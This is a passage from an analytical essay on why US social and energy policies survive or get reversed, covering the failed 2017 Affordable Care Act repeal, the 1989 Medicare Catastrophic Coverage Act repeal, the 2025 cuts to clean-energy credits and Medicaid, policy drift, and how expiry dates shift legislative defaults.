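| Health Care Freedom Act ("skinny repeal") | Kept both | Senate, 28 July: failed 49–51 | 16 million |
| Graham–Cassidy | Replaced both with grants to states | No vote | No full estimate |

The "skinny" bill abolished the penalty for being uninsured and left most of the law alone. McConnell released the text at 10 p.m. on 27 July, and the Senate had rejected it by 1:30 the next morning (Mukherjee, 2017, *John McCain Helps Sink GOP's Obamacare Repeal*). Leaders meant to negotiate a fuller bill with the House in conference. Several Republican senators reportedly agreed to vote for the skinny bill only if the House would not simply pass it into law, according to the medical news site AJMC. Leaders in both chambers therefore sought votes by assuring members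 that the bill in front of them would not take effect.

Collins and Murkowski voted no again. John McCain of Arizona, who had interrupted treatment for brain cancer to return to Washington, joined them. His vote was unexpected, KFF Health News reported, and it defeated the bill.

In September, Lindsey Graham, Bill Cassidy and two other Republican senators tried again. Their bill would have turned the money for the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits into block grants worth $1.176 trillion over seven years, and capped funding for the rest of Medicaid. The Senate's authority to pass a health bill through reconciliation expired on 30 September, and leaders dropped the bill without a vote.

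### Whether recipients fought for the law

Patients loudly told lawmakers that they feared losing coverage, according to California Healthline's *GOP Failure To Replace The Health Law Was Years In The Making*. Local groups formed to defend the law, and the talk show host Jimmy Kimmel urged millions of viewers to call their senators about the Graham–Cassidy bill. But nobody has systematic data on who protested. Campbell (2020) calls the evidence anecdotal in *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks* and notes that researchers have mostly studied voting because the records are better. Many of the protesters may have been Democrats who would have opposed almost anything the new government did.

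Campbell also gives reasons to expect that the law's recipients would be hard to organise. Pensioners can recognise one another, and in some places they live together. The Affordable Care Act covered some people through Medicaid, some through subsidised private plans and some under 26 through their parents' insurance. They had little way of knowing who else the law had helped, and hardly any organisations existed to bring them together. Some would not have been grateful for the law anyway. In a January 2017 poll, 27 percent of Americans said it had helped them and 26 percent said it had harmed them.

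The turnout studies support the same conclusion, since the Medicaid expansion's effect on turnout had disappeared by 2016. The claim that recipients saved the law therefore rests mainly on memories of crowded meetings. A small number of people could still have had a large effect, because a senator's office probably notices a few hundred worried parents more than a one-point change in turnout.

### How the threat of repeal changed opinion

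The evidence that opinion shifted is much stronger. In KFF's regular poll, 41 percent of Americans viewed the law favourably in May 2010 and 44 percent unfavourably. In October 2016 each group stood at 45 percent. From January 2017 supporters outnumbered opponents, and in June the favourable share passed 50 percent for the first time. In most polls that summer, the law was more than twice as popular as the Republican bills.

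Jacobs and Mettler had looked for growing support for the law before repeal was a serious threat. They interviewed 1,200 adults in autumn 2010, including 200 extra people from low-income households, and returned to the same people in 2012 and 2014. In 2014, 792 of the original group, about two thirds, took part.

People who had gained insurance by 2014 had 2.7 times the odds of reporting a greater effect of the law on their family's access to care, compared with people who had insurance in both years. But gaining insurance had no measurable effect on their opinion of the law as a whole. That opinion depended on their party, their trust in the government and, most of all, whether they thought the law was good for the country. This last factor explains little, because people who like a law will usually say that it is good for the country.

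Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu (2022), in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, added interviews from 2016 and 2018. They argue that opinion changes under "policy threat", when a policy's opponents gain the power to end it. The threat makes people notice benefits they had taken for granted and sets off loss aversion. They expected this effect even among people whose own party wanted repeal.

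They measured opinion on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. After accounting for people's earlier views, they estimated that strong Republicans had moved from about 3 in the earlier surveys to about 4 in 2018. Strong Democrats averaged about 6 and moved less. Support also rose by about 0.65 points more among people with incomes under $35,000 than among those with higher incomes. People who said the law had done nothing for them used to like it less than people who said it had helped them a great deal, but by 2018 the two groups liked it about equally.

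The threat of repeal also seems to have changed how much health care influenced people's votes. Until 2016, strong supporters of both parties gave it similar importance when choosing candidates. In 2018, it mattered more to strong Democrats than before and less to strong Republicans.

However, the study does not measure threat directly. It compares 2018 with earlier years, so anything else that changed between the autumns of 2016 and 2018 could have produced the same result. Mettler and colleagues checked opinion on Social Security spending and immigration and found no similar shift, which makes a general change of mood a less likely explanation. But Congress had voted before the 2018 survey to abolish the penalty for being uninsured, the law's most disliked feature, and some Republicans may have liked the law better without it. Only 524 of the original 1,200 people answered all five surveys,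 although people who disliked the law in 2010 were just slightly more likely to drop out by 2016 than people who liked it.

KFF's polls provide better evidence on timing, because they show support for the law rising before the Senate voted. They fit the pattern Pierson found in the 1980s. But the House passed its repeal bill while support for the law was rising, and 49 senators voted for the last Senate bill after that support had risen above 50 percent. Most Republican politicians answer first to Republican voters, and strong Republicans still disliked the law in 2018.

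### What doctors, hospitals, insurers and governors did

Doctors, insurers and business groups had helped defeat earlier attempts at health reform, and the Affordable Care Act was designed partly to win them over with new paying customers. *Healthcare Reform Repeal Efforts in the United States in 2017* (Hoornbeek, Lanese and colleagues, 2018) examined whether this had worked, using letters, testimony, briefs and press statements that seven national groups issued between December 2016 and the end of 2017.

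| Group | Whom it represents | Position on the law | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association | Hospitals | For | 25 |
| American Medical Association | Doctors | For | 21 |
| Federation of American Hospitals | Investor-owned hospitals | For | 12 |
| America's Health Insurance Plans | Insurers | For | 12 |
| Small Business Majority | Small firms (liberal-leaning) | For | 11 |
| National Federation of Independent Business | Small firms | Against | 7 |
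| US Chamber of Commerce | Firms of all sizes | Against | 7 |

Groups that favoured the law account for 81 of the 95 documents, although a letter signed by several groups counts once for each of them. Hospitals, for example, stood to lose at least $165 billion in revenue from repeal, according to a study for the two hospital associations. Some groups had also changed their minds. Doctors had been divided over the law in 2010. The Chamber of Commerce fought it hard until 2014, but then decided that it would last and did little to help repeal it.

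This is good evidence that the law had changed what organised interests wanted, but weak evidence that those interests decided the outcome. Hoornbeek and colleagues say that they did not design the study to show the second point. Counting documents misses private meetings and campaign donations. The House passed its bill despite the objections of doctors and hospitals. Béland and colleagues describe the health industry's campaign as muted compared with its attack on President Clinton's reform plan in 1993.

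Governors had a more direct interest. Sixteen states with Republican governors had expanded Medicaid by the start of 2017, and 87 percent of people in those states told KFF it was important to keep the extra federal money. The Republican governors of Ohio, Michigan and Nevada defended the expansion. Murkowski and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia told McConnell they opposed ending it, but the Better Care bill would still have ended it.

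If pressure from states that had expanded Medicaid caused repeal to fail, Republican senators from those states should have been more likely to vote no. Béland and colleagues tested this with the votes of all 52 Republican senators, taking account of how conservative each was and the change in enrolment in the state's insurance marketplace. On the Better Care bill, they found no clear difference between senators from expansion states and the rest. Leaders had offered Capito and Rob Portman of Ohio extra money to treat opioid addiction, and both voted for the bill.

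The difference appeared the next day, when the Senate voted on ending the expansion and the tax credits with no replacement. The odds of voting yes were about one ninth as high for a senator from an expansion state as for a similar senator from elsewhere. The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few senators, and it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But the vote count shows the same pattern. Pear and Kaplan (2017) report in *Senate Rejects Slimmed Down Obamacare Repeal as McCain Votes No* that seven Republicans voted no. Five of the seven came from expansion states.

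Most Republican senators from states that had expanded Medicaid still voted yes. The expansion therefore seems to have swayed a few senators, which was enough to matter because the party could lose only two votes.

### Why Republicans could not agree on a replacement

Republicans had promised for seven years to repeal and replace the law but had not agreed on a replacement, partly because Democrats had already used the most obvious conservative design. The law's subsidies for private insurance and its requirement to buy coverage resembled a proposal from the conservative Heritage Foundation and a Massachusetts law signed by a Republican governor. Some conservatives also considered any plan that kept the subsidies a failure to repeal the law.

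Republicans had also made promises that were hard to keep at the same time. They wanted to abolish the penalty for being uninsured, lower premiums and keep the popular rule that insurers must accept people who are already ill. Suppose 100 people buy insurance at the same premium. Eighty are healthy and cost the insurer $2,000 a year each, and twenty are ill and cost $20,000 each. The premium must be $5,600 a year to cover these costs. If half the healthy people leave once there is no penalty, it must rise to $8,000 for the remaining 60. A government can then accept the higher premium, pay for part of it with taxes or let insurers charge ill people more. Each choice would have broken a promise or lost some Republicans' votes.

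Nine Republicans voted against the Better Care bill, including Rand Paul and Mike Lee, who thought it kept too much of the law, and Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski, who thought it took away too much. Béland and colleagues conclude that these divisions explain the bill's failure better than policy feedback does. They give the same explanation for the failure of Graham–Cassidy.

But division and feedback are hard to separate. The bill that the Senate rejected on 26 July was close to the one that Congress had passed in the winter of 2015–16 and Obama had vetoed. Six of the seven Republicans who now voted no had voted for the earlier version. Their party had not become more moderate in those 18 months, but a yes vote would now take insurance away from people. Capito said, "I did not come to Washington to hurt people." Feedback can therefore explain some of the moderates' objections, but not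 why Paul and Lee wanted the bills to go further.

### Senate rules and John McCain

None of the three Senate bills won even a simple majority, so the 60-vote hurdle did not directly save the law. The Better Care vote required 60 because the bill included late changes that CBO had not assessed, but only 43 senators supported it. Both later bills needed only a simple majority.

The limits on reconciliation also kept Republicans from putting a complete replacement in one bill, but the need for Senate approval mattered more. A British government that won a vote like the one in the House would normally have been able to enact its bill. But the House vote does not prove that a single-chamber Congress would have repealed the Affordable Care Act, because some members voted yes only on the assurance that the bill would go no further.

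McCain's vote is the hardest to explain. Béland and colleagues found that senators' conservatism could predict every vote on the "skinny" bill except his. Arizona's Medicaid expansion does not readily explain his vote against the bill, which left the expansion alone. Three days earlier, he had voted for the Better Care bill, which would have ended it. He also had little to fear from voters, since he had won a new six-year term the previous November and was gravely ill. His public comments were vague and mostly concerned the process, which had involved few hearings, and his view that the bill did not really reform health care.

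### What a one-vote result can show

The repeal bill failed by one vote, so its defeat required Collins, Murkowski and McCain all to vote no and Democrats to hold all 48 of their seats. If Republicans had won one more Senate seat in 2016 and that senator had supported the bill, it would have passed despite the same opposition from hospitals, governors and patients. It would therefore be wrong to explain the 2017 result as the inevitable survival of an established program, or to treat it as proof that policy feedback does not matter.

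Even if McCain had voted yes, the law's fate would have remained unsettled. The "skinny" bill would probably have gone to a conference, and both chambers would then have had to pass the resulting bill. The Republicans who disagreed in July would have faced the same choices again.

The "skinny" repeal bill, which came closest to passing the Senate, left the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits in place. AP's *Senate rejects 'skinny repeal' of Obamacare* (2017) reported that it would still have left 16 million more people uninsured, largely because they would have chosen not to buy insurance or found it too expensive. Such losses are hard to trace to a vote in Congress, so this kind of bill should be easier to pass than one that closes a program. However, several senators saw the "skinny" bill only as a way to keep negotiating, so comparing it with the other bills is an imperfect test of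 this explanation.

The failure of repeal in 2017 did not protect the law permanently. In 2025 Republicans passed a budget law that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects to leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CBO Health Coverage Estimates of Budget Reconciliation Law* (2025).

### How Congress abolished the penalty anyway

In December 2017, less than five months after the "skinny" bill failed, Congress reduced the penalty for being uninsured to zero. The change was part of a $1.5 trillion tax cut that passed on party lines. Collins and Murkowski voted for the tax law, though they had voted against the "skinny" bill, whose main provision was to end the penalty.

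The penalty had few defenders among voters because its cost was visible, while its benefits were spread out and hard to notice. Anyone who paid it knew why, but few people would have known that their premiums were lower because it had led healthier people to sign up. Most people with subsidised plans would not have felt the difference, because their tax credit rose with the premium. In the example above, the Treasury would pay the extra $2,400 a year for them, and only people without a subsidy would pay it themselves.

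Support for abolishing the penalty was also shallow. In KFF's polls that autumn, 42 percent of Americans opposed ending it, and the figure rose by about 20 points when interviewers explained the likely effects on insurance. But Republicans did not have to win support for this change on its own, because they could use the savings to help pay for tax cuts. Ending the penalty would save the government more than $300 billion, since fewer people would sign up for Medicaid or claim tax credits. Like Thatcher's sale of council houses, the change therefore came with benefits that politicians could claim credit for.

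The penalty did have organised defenders. Hospitals, doctors and insurers jointly asked Congress to keep it. Early in 2017 the insurers' association suggested ways to manage without the penalty, but later fought to save it. These groups were much quieter by the end of the year. Of the 95 documents that Hoornbeek and colleagues collected, 49 date from the five months when the Senate was considering its health bills and only nine from the last three months of the year.

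That autumn, the same groups lost a fight over federal payments to insurers for reducing poorer customers' medical charges. Even the Chamber of Commerce joined hospitals, doctors and insurers in asking for the payments to continue. The Trump administration ended the payments without a vote in Congress, and Republican leaders then blocked a bipartisan Senate bill that would have restored them. The law's defenders had needed only to deny the other side a majority in July, but to restore the payments they needed their own majority and the cooperation of the leaders who decided what came to a vote.

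## How policies with many beneficiaries have been reversed

Congress ends federal programs more often than the long life of Social Security suggests. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) traced every domestic program the federal government created between 1971 and 2003, separating those that died from those that Congress restructured. According to a discussion of the findings published by the Niskanen Center, a program has a four to five percent chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years, including about a one percent chance of outright termination. At that rate, between a third and two fifths of programs would die or change form within a decade. About 15 percent died within 20 years, and the risk was highest in the first ten.

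These figures give a small grant scheme the same weight as Medicaid, so they are a poor guide to what happens to large programs. They are more useful for showing when programs are at risk. Congress was most likely to end, restructure or cut a program when its partisan make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that created the program.

Repeals of major laws are rarer. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) found 89 between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. No government publication lists repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference books. Their list includes tax laws repealed in the 1920s and the Chinese Exclusion Acts, repealed in the 1940s. It leaves out laws that Congress stopped funding or allowed to expire. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) explains that repeals are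 most common when a united party takes control of Congress after a long time in the minority. Tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed.

A bill that creates a program can include something for many members of Congress, but a repeal offers them only a choice between the law and whatever came before it. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* gives this as one reason repeals were less likely to pass than any other type of bill over a 60-year period. Most successful repeals come within ten years of a law's passage. Ragusa also found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly.

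Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, use newspaper coverage and party platforms to identify three major campaigns for repeal in domestic policy since 1900, two of which failed. The campaign against Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, succeeded in 1933. Unions and Democrats never repealed the clause of a 1947 labour law that lets states ban compulsory union fees, and Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017. Most of the 89 repeals on Ragusa and Birkhead's list therefore happened without a campaign on this scale.

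### How a policy can undermine itself

Some reversals begin with the policy's own effects. Most early research on policy feedback focused on how programs build support, but the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver argued in 2015 that programs can also build opposition, and described three ways this happens.

In the first, a policy turns out to harm organised groups that had accepted it or paid little attention to it. The European Union's support for biofuels, for example, began with the backing of farmers, manufacturers and environmentalists. As its effects on land use and food prices became clear, some of these supporters turned against it, and the EU reduced its support without ending it.

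The second depends on loss aversion, which usually protects a program. If a policy imposes losses as well as benefits, voters may notice the losses more, and ambitious politicians can win support by drawing attention to them. The third is a growing choice of alternatives. People who are unhappy with a policy have a reason to pay for research into alternatives, and a government is more likely to abandon a policy when it has a workable replacement, which Republicans lacked in 2017.

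A policy can produce support and opposition at the same time, so the balance between them is what matters. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, likewise treats backlash as something a policy can generate. It is often hard to tell whether a policy created its opponents or failed to win them over.

### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 is the clearest American example of such a reversal. It protected older and disabled people on Medicare from very large hospital and doctors' bills, and was the program's biggest expansion since Congress created it in 1965. The House passed it by 328 votes to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11, according to California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was Catastrophic*. President Reagan signed it on 1 July 1988. The House voted 360 to 66 to repeal it in October 1989, and Congress completed the repeal that November.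 Even allowing for turnover, more than 200 representatives must have voted for both the law and its repeal.

The trouble came from how Congress paid for it. Both parties had agreed that the 33 million people on Medicare should bear the whole cost. Everyone on Medicare paid an extra $4 a month, and those who owed income tax also paid a surtax of $22.50 for every $150 they owed, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Medicare Tax Revolt of 1989*. A pensioner with an income tax bill of $2,000 would pay a $300 surtax and $48 a year in monthly charges. The surtax was capped at $800 a person in 1989, so it stopped rising once someone's income tax bill reached about $5,300.

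Moon, in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, reports that the 70 percent of people on Medicare with the lowest incomes would have had lower health costs overall under the act. But much of this gain would have gone to the few who became seriously ill. In 1983, seven percent of older people accounted for 65 percent of Medicare's payments, according to Morreale (1991), in *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*. Healthy pensioners could calculate their surtax exactly without knowing whether the new insurance would ever pay out for them. Congress also started the charges early but phased in some of the benefits over several years.

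Many better-off retirees had similar cover from a former employer, so they would be paying for something they already had. Others objected to subsidising poorer pensioners, or complained that the law did nothing about the cost of nursing homes, which worried them more. The Los Angeles Times' *House Acts on Protests by Elderly, Votes Repeal of Catastrophic Health Insurance* reported these as the main complaints. The people making them voted, wrote letters and had the time to attend meetings. In August 1989 a crowd of angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, chairman of the House committee that writes tax laws.

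The political strength that protects Social Security therefore helped to undo an expansion of Medicare. AARP's support for the law did not stop the revolt. Pierson's usual imbalance was also reversed, since the costs fell on an identifiable, organised minority while the benefits went to people who mostly did not yet know they would need them.

Repeal took away partial coverage of prescription drugs, coverage of breast cancer screening, and help for people who cared for a relative at home, as the Democratic congressman Henry Waxman (1989) complained in *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better*. Congress kept several of the law's Medicaid provisions, including a requirement that states pay Medicare premiums for poor pensioners. Those provisions did not depend on the surtax. Congress did not add general drug coverage to Medicare until 2003, and this time it funded the coverage mostly from general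 taxation.

### Clean-energy credits in Republican districts

The Democrats who wrote the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had a much better chance of building a constituency. The law offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, home improvements and factories that made products such as batteries and solar panels. Official forecasts put its tax incentives and grants for clean energy at up to $730 billion over ten years. No Republican in Congress voted for it.

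Many supporters expected the money to protect the law. In *After the Green Vortex*, Nordhaus writes that they expected voters in districts that gained factories to reward Democrats. If those voters didn't, Republicans from those districts would still want the money to continue. Nordhaus is a long-standing critic of this approach, but the description matches where the investment went. By September 2024 companies had announced about $421 billion of projects that could qualify for the credits, and $327 billion of that, or 78 percent, was in districts with Republican representatives.

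In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked Speaker Mike Johnson not to repeal the energy credits. Fourteen of them were still in the House the following January, when Republicans held it by only a few seats. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, scored the other House Republicans on the investment in their districts, how closely contested their seats were and their votes on environmental issues. They identified 18 more possible opponents of a large-scale repeal, for a total of 32. They warned that party leaders might win over some of the 32, but concluded that wholesale repeal would be difficult.

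On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that ended most of the credits early. None of the 14 or the other 18 voted against it. The two Republicans who voted no wanted deeper spending cuts. Three Democratic seats were empty because members had died, and three Republicans did not vote yes or no, so the bill was slightly more secure than it looks from the one-vote margin. Even so, a few of the 32 could have forced the leaders to rewrite it.

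The Senate softened the energy cuts, and the House accepted its version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was the only one of the 32 to vote no. He objected to the Senate's changes to Medicaid, and Mihan and Fankhauser had recorded no clean-energy investment in his district.

| Tax credit | What the final 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles bought after 30 September 2025 |
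| Home solar panels and insulation | Ended it after 31 December 2025 |
| Wind and solar power plants | Limited it to projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 |
| Hydrogen production | Required construction to start by the end of 2027, five years earlier than before |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage projects | Kept it in full for projects that start construction by the end of 2033 |
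| Factory production of clean-energy parts | Kept most of it, but ended it for wind turbine parts after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Kept it |

The House bill would have given most new power projects only 60 days after the law passed to start construction. The final law gave wind and solar developers a year and other technologies much longer, and senators removed a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects. Four Republican senators had publicly asked their leaders in April to protect the credits. The credits' beneficiaries therefore seem to have won delays and exemptions, although they could not stop the main cuts.

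### Why the constituency did not save the credits

Nordhaus thinks partisanship and other priorities outweighed the subsidies. Several of the 14 signatories came from New York, New Jersey and California, where the deduction for state and local taxes is worth a lot to better-off voters, and they used their bargaining power to enlarge it. The bill also extended the Republican tax cuts of 2017, most of which were due to expire at the end of 2025. A representative who wanted to save a battery factory's credit by defeating the bill would have risked a tax rise for most households and a fight with President Trump.

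The investment also went to the wrong places for this strategy. Forecasters rated 23 of the 25 Republican districts with the most investment as safe for the party. A representative in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat, and primary voters may care more about loyalty to Trump than about a factory. Only two of the 25 districts' representatives had signed the letter.

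Another explanation is that the law was too new. Many of the announced factories did not exist yet in May 2025, and a company that has not started building has less to lose than one with a finished plant. Galvin and Thurston note that some policies never take hold. Nordhaus argues that environmental reviews and other procedural requirements also slowed the spending. This explanation fits the fact that credits for factory production survived, since companies had made large commitments there, while credits for car buyers, who could take the money and had no obligations afterward, ended quickly.

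Time cannot be the whole explanation. Wind farms had received a federal tax credit since 1992, with occasional gaps, and many workers and landowners in Republican states benefited from the industry. Wind still did worse than advanced nuclear power, which had hardly any plants to defend. Republicans liked nuclear power, and many of them, including Trump, disliked wind.

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises computer chip factories, about two weeks before the Inflation Reduction Act. Some Republicans voted for it, and Nordhaus credits their involvement for its survival. The 2025 law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. Ragusa had predicted that both laws had a good chance of surviving, partly because both sent money to Republican districts. Their different fates suggest that this money and the laws' age mattered less than what the governing party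 thought of each policy. But chip factories also appeal to people worried about China, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of bipartisan support.

Voters may also not have known that the Inflation Reduction Act was the source of their benefits. In a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll a year after it passed, about seven in ten Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. Someone who gets a job at a battery factory is likely to credit the company, and tax credits are the kind of benefit that Mettler found people overlook. This helps to explain the lack of a public outcry, but not the votes of the 14 signatories, who knew where the money came from.

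Sending money directly to households does not guarantee that they will give the policy credit. From 2019 Canada's federal government charged consumers for the carbon in their fuel, in provinces without a similar policy of their own, and returned about 90 percent of the proceeds to households. In 2024 the charge added 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol. At that rate, a family of four in Ontario that bought 2,000 litres a year paid C$352, plus a charge on its heating, and received C$1,120. By official estimates, most households got back more than they paid directly. But drivers saw the price whenever they filled up, many people did not know about the rebate or underestimated it, and the Conservative opposition campaigned for years to "axe the tax". In March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April and kept the separate system for large industrial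 polluters. The Liberals, who had introduced the consumer charge, won an election four weeks after it ended.

### Medicaid cuts with late start dates

The law that cut the energy credits also cut federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. Medicaid had far more beneficiaries than the energy credits, and hospitals and governors had defended it in 2017. Republicans passed the cuts partly by avoiding the changes that these defenders had fought hardest. The law kept the Medicaid expansion and the 90 percent federal match, so it did not activate the states' trigger laws. It also left out the block grants and per-person caps on federal spending that Republicans had proposed earlier.

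| Change to Medicaid | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Ban on new or higher state taxes on hospitals and most other providers | July 2025 |
| Eligibility checks every six months, instead of every year, for adults in the expansion | End of December 2026 |
| Work requirement of 80 hours a month for adults in the expansion | 1 January 2027 at the latest, though states can ask for a delay of up to two years |
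| Gradually lower limit on hospital taxes in states that expanded Medicaid | October 2027 |
| Gradual cuts to the extra payments that states arrange for hospitals | January 2028 |
| Charges of up to $35 for some services, for adults in the expansion with incomes above the poverty level | October 2028 |

Pierson described similar methods in his account of the 1980s. Most of the cuts start after the elections of November 2026, some only shortly before the presidential election of 2028. The limits on hospital taxes are hard for voters to follow, and states will have to decide what to cut when money runs short. The work requirement separates working-age adults from pensioners, children and people with disabilities, who are exempt. Congress also added a $50 billion fund for rural health care, which compensated some of the hospitals with the most to lose.

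A work requirement can remove many people from Medicaid without changing the income limit. Arkansas introduced one in 2018, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage before a court stopped it the following year. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment and estimated that more than 95 percent of the people subject to the rule already met it or should have been exempt. Many therefore probably lost coverage because they had not reported their hours or did not know they had to. People who lose coverage this way may blame the state office or themselves before they blame Congress.

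Some Republicans still objected. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina warned that 663,000 people in his state could lose coverage, announced that he would not run again and voted no. Susan Collins and Rand Paul also voted no, and Vice President JD Vance broke the 50–50 tie. Josh Hawley of Missouri had campaigned against Medicaid cuts but voted yes. Two weeks later he introduced a bill to undo the cuts to hospital funding.

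Hawley's bill points to a weakness of late start dates. They reduce blame, but they also give the losers several years to get the cuts cancelled before anyone feels them. Congress has often postponed or cancelled such measures before they took effect. The Affordable Care Act included a tax on expensive employer health plans that was due to start in 2018. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Congress has also repeatedly postponed the same act's cuts to payments for hospitals with many poor patients. It could do the same with the hospital cuts in the 2025 law, because hospitals can lobby every year until the cuts start. People who will lose coverage for missing a form are much harder to organise, because they don't yet know they will lose it.

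### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By the next afternoon, the Associated Press had projected that they would hold at least 237 of the 435 House seats and 54 of the 100 Senate seats, as Armour and Seitz (2026) report in *Democrats' Election Rout Is Poised To Dramatically Reorder Federal Health Policy*. Democrats plan to try to reverse the cuts to Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act, and say voters have given them a mandate to do so.

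Voters told pollsters before the election that health care costs were one of their main concerns. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also weighing the war with Iran, mass deportations and government contracting scandals. The result is not a good test of whether voters punish politicians for taking away Medicaid, because in most states the largest losses of coverage had not begun. Higher premiums after the enhanced tax credits expired were a more immediate grievance. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare places that were affected differently, as Kogan did in Tennessee.

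Winning Congress would also not be enough for Democrats to restore the money cut from the Affordable Care Act. With 54 senators, they could pass most of the spending changes through reconciliation, but Trump could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 53 and 13 more than Democrats are projected to have. The same rules helped protect the Act while Obama was president.

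Trump may be willing to bargain. He told Politico after the election that he did not want to spend two years "vetoing everything". Democrats could also attach changes to spending bills that he needs. But the cuts will become harder to reverse over time. The work requirement takes effect by 1 January, before the new members' terms begin on 3 January. When a new president takes office in 2029, states will have spent two years running the new checks, and contractors will have built the systems to record people's hours.

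### Erosion without a vote

In a 2004 article, the political scientist Jacob Hacker argued that research on retrenchment had focused too much on formal changes to programs. He used the word "drift" for the erosion that happens when lawmakers leave a policy unchanged while the world around it changes, as they have done with the federal minimum wage.

Prices in the United States rose by about half between 2009 and 2025, so the federal minimum wage, which stayed at $7.25 an hour, lost about a third of its value. A bill to cut it to $4.83 in 2009 would have reduced its buying power by the same amount, but it would have caused an outcry and needed 60 votes in the Senate, while opponents of an increase needed only 41 to block one. Many states have raised their own minimum wages, so the loss falls mainly on workers in the states that have not.

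Even Social Security has partly eroded in this way. In 1983 Congress began to tax the benefits of single pensioners with incomes above $25,000 and couples with incomes above $32,000, and it never raised these thresholds with inflation. Fewer than one in ten recipients paid the tax at first, but by the early 2020s about half did. Benefits rise with inflation, but the government now takes part of them back from tens of millions of people whom the original tax would have spared.

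Hacker's main examples were private pensions and health insurance, which the US government encourages through tax breaks. Many employers switched from pensions that guaranteed an income for life to savings accounts, which left workers to bear the risk of a bad investment or a long retirement. American workers became less secure even though Congress did not abolish anything.

The concept of drift is easy to apply too broadly, because almost any policy fits the world less well after 20 years. A stronger case for drift needs evidence that lawmakers knew about the problem and that someone blocked an available remedy. Such evidence exists for the minimum wage. In March 2021, for example, the Senate voted 58 to 42 against a proposal to raise it to $15. For other programs, it can be hard to tell whether opponents prevented an update or nobody tried very hard to get one.

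### Which reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik examined what happened to laws that took privileges away from organised groups to benefit the general public. These groups had good reasons to try to get their privileges back.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent and paid for the cut by closing many tax breaks. Economists and both parties praised it. But lobbyists could still ask for new tax breaks, congressional committees could still grant them, and hardly anyone had a strong interest in keeping the tax code simple. Congress raised the top rate in 1990 and 1993 and added many new breaks over the following years.

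In 1996 Congress replaced farm subsidies that rose when crop prices fell with fixed payments that were supposed to decline over seven years. When prices dropped in 1998, farmers asked for help and Congress gave them emergency money. In 2002 it restored subsidies linked to prices. The reform had left the farm lobby and the agriculture committees as strong as before.

Airline deregulation lasted much better. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress ended these controls and closed the agency at the end of 1984. Airlines reorganised their networks around hub airports, new low-cost companies entered the market and some old ones went bankrupt. The surviving companies had invested heavily in the new system, and the industry no longer had a common interest in restoring the controls.

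Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the groups and institutions that supported the old policy and leads others to invest in the new one. He chose his cases to illustrate different outcomes, so they cannot show how often this happens. The Inflation Reduction Act only partly met these conditions. It attracted large investments, but oil and gas companies remained strong and closely tied to the Republican Party.

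## What an expiry date changes

Republicans had to win votes in both houses of Congress to end the Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits early. The same act extended the enhanced premium tax credits for health insurance only through 2025, so Republicans did not have to pass anything to end them.

In 1789, the First Congress debated whether its law on import duties should have an end date. Some members thought it unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry, a representative from Massachusetts, replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). James Madison's proposal to include an end date won.

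### Who needs the votes

Gersen explains that a temporary law formally differs from a permanent one only in its default, which is what happens if the legislature does nothing. This would hardly matter in a single-chamber legislature where 51 of 100 members could pass anything, because the larger side would win either way. The default matters more when laws are harder to pass. The table shows its effect in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, assuming everyone votes and the House and the president accept the result.

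| Senators who want to keep the policy | Permanent law | Expiring law |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | Opponents can repeal it | It lapses |
| 41 to 59 | It stays | It lapses |
| 60 or more | It stays | Supporters can renew it |

If 50 senators want to keep a policy and 50 want to end it, the policy continues unless an earlier Congress gave it an end date.

The veto widens the gap between the support needed to keep a permanent law and the support needed to renew an expiring one. A president who likes a permanent law can block its repeal with only 34 senators, because overriding a veto takes 67. If the president dislikes an expiring law, its supporters need 67 senators and 290 of the 435 representatives to renew it.

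Budget reconciliation narrows the gap, because a permanent spending program then needs about 50 defenders in the Senate instead of 41, and an expiring one needs about 50 instead of 60. But the House, the Senate and the president can each still stop a bill, so when different parties control them, permanent laws tend to stay in force and temporary ones tend to lapse.

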